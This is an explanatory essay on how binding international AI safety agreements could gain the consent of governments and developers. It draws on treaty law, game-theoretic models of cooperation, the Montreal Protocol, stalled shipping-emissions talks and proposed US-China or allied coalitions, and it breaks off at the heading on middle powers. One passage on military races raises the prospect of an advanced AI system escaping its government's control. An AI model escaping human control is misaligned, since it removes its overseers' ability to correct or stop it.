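# How binding international AI safety agreements win the support of governments and industry

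## What a binding AI safety arrangement is and whose consent it needs

In an international AI safety agreement, governments accept common rules on building and releasing advanced AI systems. Proposals for one have circulated for several years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes suggestions for international bodies that would set standards, check whether states follow them, or search for unauthorised AI development. Most such rules would apply to frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and their governments treat AI as a field of national competition.

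Consent to a binding AI safety agreement is hard to get because rival governments have to agree on a text, the legislatures and agencies inside each country have to let it through, and AI developers have to carry it out. Only some of this consent is legally required. Developers don't get a vote on a treaty, but they own the models and employ many of the people who understand them best, so a government that regulates them over their objections still needs a lot of cooperation from them.

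### What makes an arrangement binding

An arrangement is binding if it creates legal duties for the states that have consented to it. Binding arrangements are usually treaties, and the main rules for making them are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states.

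An agreement's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration as a statement of aspirations. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no legal duty. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the governments intended, which can be hard for outsiders to establish.

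Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their national law to justify failing to do so. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may have grounds to suspend or end the treaty. A political declaration creates none of these legal duties or remedies, but in practice the two differ less than they do in law. *What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) compared agreements on the environment, finance and human rights, and reported that states that fall short more commonly face bad publicity than direct penalties. Much of the value of a binding treaty is probably domestic, because ratification gives a government a reason to pass the law that makes the treaty's rules enforceable.

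Companies cannot become parties to such a treaty. The Vienna Convention deals with agreements between states, and a companion convention of 1986 deals with international organisations, but neither covers private firms. A treaty can therefore bind a company only through national law. United Nations sanctions work in a similar way. The Security Council votes for them, and then, as Wasil and colleagues note, each member state has to implement them nationally. Treaty law does not cover a company's own safety pledge, which the company writes and can usually change.

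### One rule, from proposal to duty

A hypothetical rule might bar companies from releasing a frontier model until an independent body has tested it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came close to proposing such a rule on 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged states to develop a common framework within a year and said that countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. A secretary-general cannot bind anyone, so a government has to take up the idea, and its **foreign ministry** can block it. Officials there may decline to put the rule on an agenda, or steer it into a non-binding declaration. They also control who may speak for the state. Anyone other than a head of state, head of government or foreign minister normally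 needs a formal document of authority, known as "full powers", to commit a country to a treaty.

The **security agencies** get involved before negotiators receive their instructions. Independent testing lets outsiders examine systems that the armed forces may use or that intelligence services regard as national assets. The agencies could oppose a testing rule outright or ask for a military exemption that would narrow it. The Bridgetown summit left military AI aside, according to a preview cited in the Berliner Zeitung article *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of worries about proprietary information. The same worry would apply to AI models, which can be both trade secrets and strategic assets.

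Next, other governments must agree to the text, including at least one **rival state**. By default, every participating state must consent to the wording. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose a different rule. Even then, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If most of the world adopted the testing rule but either the United States or China refused, developers in that country would carry on as before.

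The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, have run into this problem. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Campaigners say most states favoured work toward a treaty, and they blame Russia and the United States for the weak result. Their account is consistent with this problem, since a treaty would lose much of its effect without those two countries.

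If the United States and China both sign a treaty that requires ratification, their signatures do not yet express consent to its duties, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. But each must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. If the treaty required AI models to be tested before release, a government that had signed it might breach this obligation by dismantling its only testing agency. Its developers could still release untested models immediately after it signed.

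A state ratifies a treaty to confirm that it accepts the treaty's duties, and its **legislature** can have a chance to block the treaty before then. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. O'Brien and Gowan cite the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an agreement that failed in Congress. A state can also ratify with a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions for that state, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Security agencies that failed to get an exemption during negotiations could get it through a reservation.

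Even then the treaty may bind nobody for years. A treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it or, if the text sets no rule, once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. Diplomats finished the Vienna Convention itself in 1969 and Britain ratified it in 1971, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Some treaties also require that states of a particular kind be among those that ratify. Drafters of a testing treaty might well require both the United States and China, because without them the rule would not cover most of the models it is meant for. Either country could then keep the treaty from ever entering into force.

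The rule then has to become national law, which in many countries requires a separate vote, so the legislature decides a second time. If the law didn't pass, the state would be in breach of the agreement, but companies would not be bound by it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the United States has no federal law or regulation requiring AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress.

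A **regulator** then has to interpret the statute, deciding which models count as "frontier", who counts as independent, and what result counts as a failure. These decisions determine which companies the duty falls on, for example any firm that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power and offers it to the public. A regulator can make the rule ineffective without opposing it, by setting the threshold above every existing model or by lacking the staff to run the tests. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one. China has more regulation but no single specialised authority for AI safety. Several agencies share the oversight, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes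 with no power to demand access to a company's most advanced models.

The last party is the **developer**, which can challenge the regulation in court or give the testers too little access to reach a meaningful verdict. It can also keep its strongest model for internal use, where a rule about release does not apply. Drafters could close this gap by also covering internal use, but they would probably face more opposition.

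A state can also withdraw its consent. Treaties often include exit terms, and where a treaty has none but implies a right to leave, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Governments also stop cooperating without withdrawing, as Russia did in February 2023 when it suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but Wasil and colleagues observe that without inspections it became harder to confirm that either was doing so.

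### What negotiators can trade, and what they can do early

Negotiators are tempted to ask for less because so many people can stop a rule. *Depth* is how far an agreement makes its parties change what they would otherwise do. If every large developer already hired outside testers before each release, a treaty requiring exactly that would be shallow, while one that let the testers block a release would be deep. *Breadth* is how many states take part, and which. The Chemical Weapons Convention is broad, with 193 member states, while New START is narrow, with two. (O'Brien and Gowan use "breadth" differently, for the range of problems an agreement covers.) Greater depth tends to reduce breadth, since every extra demand gives somebody a new reason to refuse. O'Brien and Gowan similarly warn that strong enforcement mechanisms can drive states to a shallow agreement or to none.

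Narrow agreements also encourage *free riding*, which means benefiting from other countries' safety rules without joining the agreement. If the United States and China held their developers to the testing rule and a third country did not, the third country's companies would reach the market months sooner, and its citizens would still benefit from the more careful American and Chinese models.

Negotiators can also try to win opponents over before the stopping points arrive. *Early inclusion* means giving likely opponents a part in the negotiation while the text can still change. Asking developers' engineers to help draft the definition of a frontier model would qualify, but asking them to comment on a finished draft would not. O'Brien and Gowan favour building a high degree of consent early because they find that even well-designed agreements fail without political support. But the domestic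 constituencies they list are political parties, government bureaucracies and civil society groups, so their advice may not apply to the companies a rule would regulate.

A *voluntary pre-commitment* is a public promise about safety that a developer makes before any law or treaty requires it. One example is the White House accord that leading American AI companies signed in September 2026. The signatories agreed to find and fix safety problems, but according to Delo, the accord neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a deadline for reporting.

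### The position at the end of 2026

According to public reporting up to late November 2026, the leading AI powers have concluded no binding agreement on frontier safety. The one binding AI treaty open for signature, the Council of Europe's convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Bridgetown summit produced a call to action that Berliner Zeitung describes as a political appeal, and the newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed French President Emmanuel Macron's own declaration, the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI of any strength. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's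 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to exchange views and set up a channel for incidents. The US Treasury Secretary told an interviewer that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

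The European Union's AI Act is binding law in 27 states and covers general-purpose models, but the EU passed it through common institutions, not through negotiation among rivals who were each free to walk away. The member states had long since given those institutions law-making powers through founding treaties such as the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which the United Nations Treaty Collection calls a quasi-constitution of the European Community. The European Parliament and the member governments adopted the Act under those powers in 2024. It applies to companies directly, without ratification by each country, and a government that loses the vote must still apply it. The United States and China share no legislature that could outvote either of them. American and Chinese developers must follow the Act when they offer their models in Europe, but it places no duty on their governments.

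## Why states join an agreement or stay outside

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state will join only if joining leaves it better off than staying outside. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing, and much of the theory comes from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource at stake.

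Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that states would not cooperate more even if every member of a treaty were certain to keep its word, at least where the cost of taking part doesn't depend on how many others do. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a punishment that stops states from leaving will also stop them from cheating. This holds only if the other members notice the cheating, which is far from certain with AI training.

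### Ten identical states

Suppose ten identical states can each limit risky AI development. A state that does so gives up 3.5, in whatever unit its government uses to weigh losses against benefits, and provides each of the ten, including itself, with a benefit of 1. In Barrett's notation, if *z* states limit development as members of an agreement, each member gets −*c* + *dz* and each outsider gets *bz*. Here *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 3.5.

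A state that acted alone would lose 2.5, so none does. Yet all ten would net 6.5 each if they acted together.

| States that limit development | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A group of four is stable. Each member nets 0.5, and if one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing. They would therefore stop cooperating too, and the state that left would end up with nothing. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 as a member and gets 4 as an outsider. Cooperation therefore stops at four members, with a total payoff of 26 out of a possible 65.

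The incentive to stay out is the same in every larger group. If one state left the full group of ten and the other nine carried on, its payoff would rise from 6.5 to 9. It would avoid the 3.5 burden of restraint but lose the benefit of 1 that it got from its own restraint, for a net gain of 2.5.

Barrett's less obvious result is that very wide cooperation survives only when it brings little gain. If the cost in the example rises to 9.5, a group of nine would lose by cooperating, so the agreement ends if any of the ten states leaves. All ten therefore join, but their combined gain is only 5. If the cost falls to 1.5, two states are enough to sustain an agreement, and the other eight free-ride. The ten states then gain 17 in total, compared with 85 under full cooperation.

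Barrett acknowledges that real states aren't identical, and four out of ten is an illustration, not a forecast. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites later work in which stable groups could be larger when costs and benefits differ between countries. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, add that a government may also sign to constrain its successors. In their model, more countries sign than in the usual one, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. Both results suggest that agreements could attract more members, but an AI agreement depends more on whether the United States and China join than on how many countries do.

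### Two ways to hold all ten together

Members can discourage a state from leaving by penalising outsiders. A state gains 2.5 by leaving the group of ten, so a penalty of at least 2.5 removes the gain. If states believe the threat, members don't have to carry it out. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation while trade continued as normal.

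He added that the sanctions need a *minimum participation clause*, under which no state is bound until a stated number or share of states has joined. Without it, the first of the ten states to join would be 2.5 worse off and would have no partners to help it penalise the rest.

Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. A country that stops selling chips to an outsider loses the sales, and the outsider may retaliate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) includes a version of its model in which members bear half the cost of the sanctions they impose. The largest stable group in that model forms when members combine sanctions on outsiders with closer connections among themselves, which suggests that a treaty should reward joining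 as well as punish refusal.

A minimum participation clause can also work without any penalty, provided states believe the others would abandon the treaty if too few joined. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have joined, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of 9, so it does better to join and get 6.5. But if nine have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine would net 5.5 each by going ahead and nothing by giving up, so they have every reason to sign a new treaty with a lower threshold. The tenth state can work this out in advance. Barrett's 1998 paper counts a threat as credible only if the countries that have to carry it out would not prefer to renegotiate, and these nine would. A threshold of four is credible, because three members would lose by going ahead without a fourth, but it only secures the group that would have formed anyway.

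### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty used both devices, and every country eventually joined. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The original text required industrial countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

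Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol penalized states that stayed outside the treaty. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, for a further ban. A non-member could keep using CFCs, but its manufacturers would lose export markets. The article exempted non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits, so a state could avoid the penalty without ratifying. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points to comparable restrictions in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste. Barrett observed in 1998 that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but had no mechanism to deter free riding.

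Under the minimum participation clause in Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A government that ratified early therefore knew that its industry would face the limits only if most of its competitors did too. The protocol met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

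Trade limits did not immediately bring in the largest developing countries. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out and asked for financial help. In June 1990 the members agreed in London to create a fund that would cover poorer states' extra costs. It had $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund was a *side payment*, a concession given to an opponent in return for support. The import ban also began in 1990, so the dates alone are not enough to determine how much the fund and the ban each contributed to these decisions.

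DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had resisted regulation for years. In September 1986, shortly before formal treaty talks opened, it came out in favour of international limits. It had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty to national rules, because a treaty would also apply to its foreign competitors. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while many of those competitors faced lighter restrictions. But DuPont did not yet accept a phase-out, and in early March 1988 it told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

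DuPont supported limits on CFCs before the Montreal Protocol negotiations, but it did not support a phase-out until six months after governments had signed. Governments did not need DuPont to agree to a phase-out to get a treaty, though its earlier support for limits surely made the American position easier to hold. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the substitutes. A frontier AI developer may have no comparable second business to fall back on.

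The Montreal Protocol's payoffs were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the country even if nobody else followed. Barrett argues that skill and leadership are not enough to repeat Montreal's success elsewhere, because the payoffs must also make the threat to punish outsiders credible. Montreal is good evidence that trade limits and a participation threshold can draw other states into an agreement that its leading members already want, but much weaker evidence about cases in which the leading members are undecided.

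### When the strongest outsider makes the threats

In a more recent case, penalties worked in the opposite direction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, had already used trade measures successfully. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article by Barrett and others reposted by the Institute of Directors, reports that ships now carry over 99 per cent of oil in line with the IMO's pollution convention, MARPOL. The article attributes this to a feedback effect in which each new member adds to the pressure on the rest. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft addition to MARPOL called the Net-Zero Framework. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), the framework would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of fuel for ships above 5,000 gross tonnes. Ships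 that missed the limits would pay into a fund that rewarded ships running on very clean fuel.

Governments were due to adopt the framework in October 2025, and WTOP News' *Nations preserve a plan to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions* (2026) reports that most observers expected this to be a formality. The United States had walked out of the April talks and warned other governments of "reciprocal measures". Before the October session, it listed penalties it was considering for states that backed the framework, including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that the 57 included some states that had voted for the framework in April.

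In the ten-state example, suppose one state stays outside and threatens to impose a loss of 5.5 on each of the other nine if they take part. Each of the nine has a net gain of exactly 5.5 from the agreement, so the threatened loss would cancel it. A powerful outsider can penalize the members more easily than they can penalize it, because it can act alone while they have to act together. American pressure was probably not the only cause of the postponement, since oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a charge on emissions. But Beveridge & Diamond attribute the loss of support between April and October to the American threats, and the changes in votes are consistent with that explanation.

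The extra year did not produce a deal. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The IMO did not drop it at the spring session, and after talks in September, observers quoted in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) thought that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions. But states put off the decision again at the session that ended on 4 December 2026. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* gives October 2027 as the new date for adoption.

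Delegates also took up a weaker text as the basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text would replace the two tiers of emissions targets with a single path for cutting emissions, at least at first, and it leaves the new targets blank. Shipping companies that missed the targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the common fund as the original framework would have required. No measure would start before 2029. Carbon Brief adds that even this version may not win enough votes.

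It is sobering for AI negotiators that a broad majority including China, along with an industry asking for clear rules, could not overcome determined American opposition. The framework's supporters also include the European Union and Brazil. The International Chamber of Shipping, a major industry body, said after the December session that the sector urgently needed regulatory certainty, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*.

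### What could serve as reward or penalty for AI

Countries that stay outside an AI safety agreement still benefit from the safety it provides, just as they benefit from a protected ozone layer. To give them a reason to join, the agreement needs a separate benefit that members can share with each other and withhold from outsiders. The usual candidate is access to advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and finds that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It reports that one attraction of this approach is that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Excludable means that suppliers can deny it to a chosen buyer, as a penalty on outsiders requires.

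Among recent proposals, the most developed version of this idea is probably the "Secure Chips Agreement" in Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in producing AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous concentrations of chips, and he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for it.

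A country without chips could rent them in data centres abroad, so a chip penalty has to cover cloud access too. Belfield would build on requirements for companies to report large computing jobs they run for foreign customers. If cloud access stayed open, the import ban would mostly move non-members' training runs into members' territory, though members could at least inspect them there.

Access to models is another possible reward. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would confine the most powerful systems to one joint international laboratory. Reserving those systems for members would give states a reason to join, but a weaker one whenever a developer publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. Members could also close their markets to AI products from countries outside the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol banned imports from non-members. The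 harm to an outsider would depend on where its companies earn their money, and a developer with a huge home market might tolerate the loss.

Shared benefits are likely to matter more than penalties to countries without a frontier developer. Belfield's agency would monitor safeguards and also promote research and access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. It could serve the same purpose as the Montreal fund by providing money or computing time to states that give up options they might otherwise want later.

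These tools work least well against the states whose membership matters most. Chip controls are strongest against countries that cannot make advanced chips and have no alternative supplier. They do little against the United States, whose companies design many of the leading chips, and they become less effective against China as Chinese manufacturers improve.

### Whether a military lead outweighs any penalty

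A government may believe that the first country to build very advanced AI will gain a decisive military advantage, which would matter far more to it than trade losses. In the ten-state example, suppose a state values such a lead at 10 and expects to get it by staying outside the agreement while the other nine hold back. It would then get 19 outside and 6.5 inside, so the penalty needed to keep it in rises from 2.5 to 12.5. No treaty has imposed on a major power a trade penalty that came close to the value of its security.

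One reply is that the calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. A state that stays outside gains a lead only if the others keep restraining themselves, and a military rival would not. This makes a minimum participation clause more credible than it was among ten equal states. Nine ordinary members would rather continue without the tenth, but neither China nor the United States would limit its developers while the other raced ahead. If refusing means that everybody races, the refusing state has to compare the agreement with a race it might lose. This reply fails if one side is confident of winning.

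Unlike a penalty, withholding chips reduces the lead a state could gain by staying outside the agreement. A state that cannot get enough computing power has no decisive advantage to weigh against the penalty. But this works only on states that depend on foreign chips.

The most fundamental argument for restraint is that winning the race might not benefit the winner. Scholefield and colleagues list loss of human control among the risks that treaty proposals address, and note that experts disagree about how likely it is. If a government thinks its own most advanced system might escape its control, restraint protects its own population first. In Barrett's model, states free ride only because the cost of restraint to each state exceeds the benefit it gets back. If the private benefit in the example rose from 1 to 4 while the cost stayed at 3.5, each state would limit development whatever the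 others did. The size of the penalty needed therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments think the technology is to its owner. A government that expects to control its systems and win the race has little reason to accept any of these replies, and no plausible trade penalty would change its mind.

### Depth against breadth

Even a government willing to join will limit what it accepts. The usual view is that an agreement can require a lot of its members or have many members, but not both. Barrett cites the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued that states comply with most treaties because the treaties require little of them, and that states avoid deep cooperation because they don't want the burden of enforcing it.

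Adding members to an agreement can weaken its rules. Suppose three states would accept at most 12, 6 and 2 months of independent testing before a developer releases a model. A rule that all three accept can require at most 2 months. Without the most reluctant state, the other two can agree on 6. On this reasoning, states that want strict rules should start in a small group and admit others later.

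In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Gilligan challenged the usual view that an agreement must weaken its commitments to attract more members. He argued that this trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose three states are willing to accept duties of 12, 6 and 2 months. If each can take on its own duty, the most reluctant state can join at 2 months and add a little safety without weakening the others' commitments. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries a ten-year delay, which widened the treaty without loosening the limits on industrial countries.

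Gilligan's solution works only if members don't much mind others doing less. Industrial countries could tolerate the Montreal Protocol's delay for developing countries because it covered only those that used few CFCs per person. AI developers, however, compete with one another. If American companies had to test their models for 12 months and Chinese companies for 2, the Chinese models would reach customers ten months earlier, and the US government would no longer accept a 12-month requirement. What each leading state will accept depends on what the others accept, so these states would again need something close to a common rule.

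The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ greatly in how strict they are. Their thresholds for regulation range from 10<sup>21</sup> computing operations in training to 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times as many. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, while the highest would just have included GPT-4. A low threshold covers many more companies, so many more governments have a reason to object. Drafters could apply Gilligan's idea to ease that problem. They would give countries without frontier developers light duties, such as tracking advanced chips, and hold countries with such developers to strict and roughly equal limits. Most countries would then give up less by joining, but the United States and China would not.

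## Which states to bring in first

The heaviest duties in an AI safety agreement would fall on the United States and China, but negotiators may not need to start with them. James Sebenius, a Harvard negotiation scholar who has studied how people build coalitions, argues that whom to approach first depends on whose agreement would change other people's answers. A negotiator can work backwards by asking whom the most reluctant party listens to, then whom those people listen to.

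Suppose Norway would sign a testing treaty whatever other countries did, India would sign once the European Union and Japan had, and the United States would sign only if China did. Norway would be easy to recruit, but its signature wouldn't persuade anyone else to sign. The EU and Japan are worth approaching early because their signatures would bring in India. But none of these signatures would affect the American decision, so a campaign that starts with willing countries could recruit a hundred of them without getting any closer to winning over the two that matter most, the United States and China.

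Negotiators have long had to choose whether to start with the hard parties or the easy ones. Sebenius described this choice in 1996 in settings as different as buying land and collecting political endorsements (cited in Muenster and Reisinger, 2026). *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* (Muenster and Reisinger, 2026) models one organiser who bargains in turn with two parties, one stronger than the other. The total gain is largest if the organiser starts with the stronger party. But when a deal with one party also benefits the other, the organiser often prefers to start with the weaker one.

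AI restraint seems to fit that description, since each country's restraint makes the others safer. A middle power or a UN official organising a treaty may therefore be tempted to start with the states that are easiest to sign up, even when starting with the strongest would produce a better result overall. The model is only a rough guide because it has just two parties and the organiser deals with each separately, whereas the United States and China would watch each other throughout.

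Proposals for AI use four main orders of recruitment:

| Who starts | Why others would follow | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | They lead AI development and have influence over most other countries | Neither accepts limits |
| The United States and its allies | Allies want American models, and China wants advanced chips | Washington has no binding rule for allies to join, and China sees a hostile bloc |
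| Middle powers | Developers want to sell in their markets | Developers hold back their models, or Washington retaliates |
| All states, through the UN | Everyone has a say and nobody has to follow a rival | One state blocks the text, or the leading powers stay out |

### The United States and China first

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a much narrower definition than the Trump administration's.

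Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states could join later, but the authors want to keep the council small so that members can change the rules quickly. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The authors estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the ban would rule out new models on that scale. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

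Scher and colleagues argue for starting with the United States and China partly because this would give the two governments time to recruit other states. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They expect nearly all other states to follow, both because of the two countries' influence and because they would be rewarded for joining and penalized for refusing.

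In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team answers the objection that non-member countries would race ahead. The team accepts that researchers could move to those countries, and that companies there could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments against joining. But non-members would struggle to get the hardware. American companies design most advanced AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine that the process requires. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore have to join early too, so this order requires more than a deal between two countries.

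The plan asks for very deep commitments from the two states with the most to give up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist and that it would cede the American lead in AI. Events in late 2026 support their assessment. The United States and China agreed on their dialogue and incident channel at a summit in September, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the channel a priority in earlier talks. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent offered no limits on AI development in a November speech. China has also refused to slow down, although it supports a role for the UN in governing AI.

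According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November. It goes further in one respect, because it concerns what armies may do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither government has written the understanding down, so it cannot set those limits. It also wouldn't restrict what companies build.

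Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" is a more obvious obstacle to an international inspectorate than to a deal between two governments. In Shenzhen he also said "we have to watch it" about the technology. The MIRI team proposes transparency and confidence-building before any limits, and the incident channel could be such a step. A shared list of incidents that each government must report to the other would be better evidence of progress. So far nothing suggests that either government is moving from exchanging information to accepting limits.

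### The United States and its allies first

Another approach is to bring China in later. The heads of some leading AI companies have called for a US-led coalition, which would have considerable leverage because it would control nearly all of the supply chain for advanced chips outside China. Allies would join to keep their access to American models and chips, and China might join later to gain access it currently lacks.

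But the United States has no binding rule for its allies to join. In an executive order signed around the start of June 2026, Trump asked developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026), but developers may decline. An ally that made the same testing compulsory would be stricter than the United States, the coalition's leader.

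The G7, whose large democracies would be an obvious core for such a coalition, has also moved away from AI safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, observed that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". When Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models in September 2026, the leaders of only two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, signed at the outset.

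Allies also have reason to doubt that Washington would keep sharing its technology. In June 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Discussing the implications for Sweden in August, Uppsala University (2026) concluded that a private company provides the strongest cyber capability available to Europe, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. A government in that position has less reason to trust an informal promise of access and may well want a treaty that guarantees it.

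China's incentive is also uncertain. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for competitive reasons, though it allows some under licence. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the restrictions would continue even if it accepted the coalition's safety rules. To make the offer attractive, Washington would have to promise to relax the restrictions, and so give up some of the advantage they protect.

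### Middle powers first

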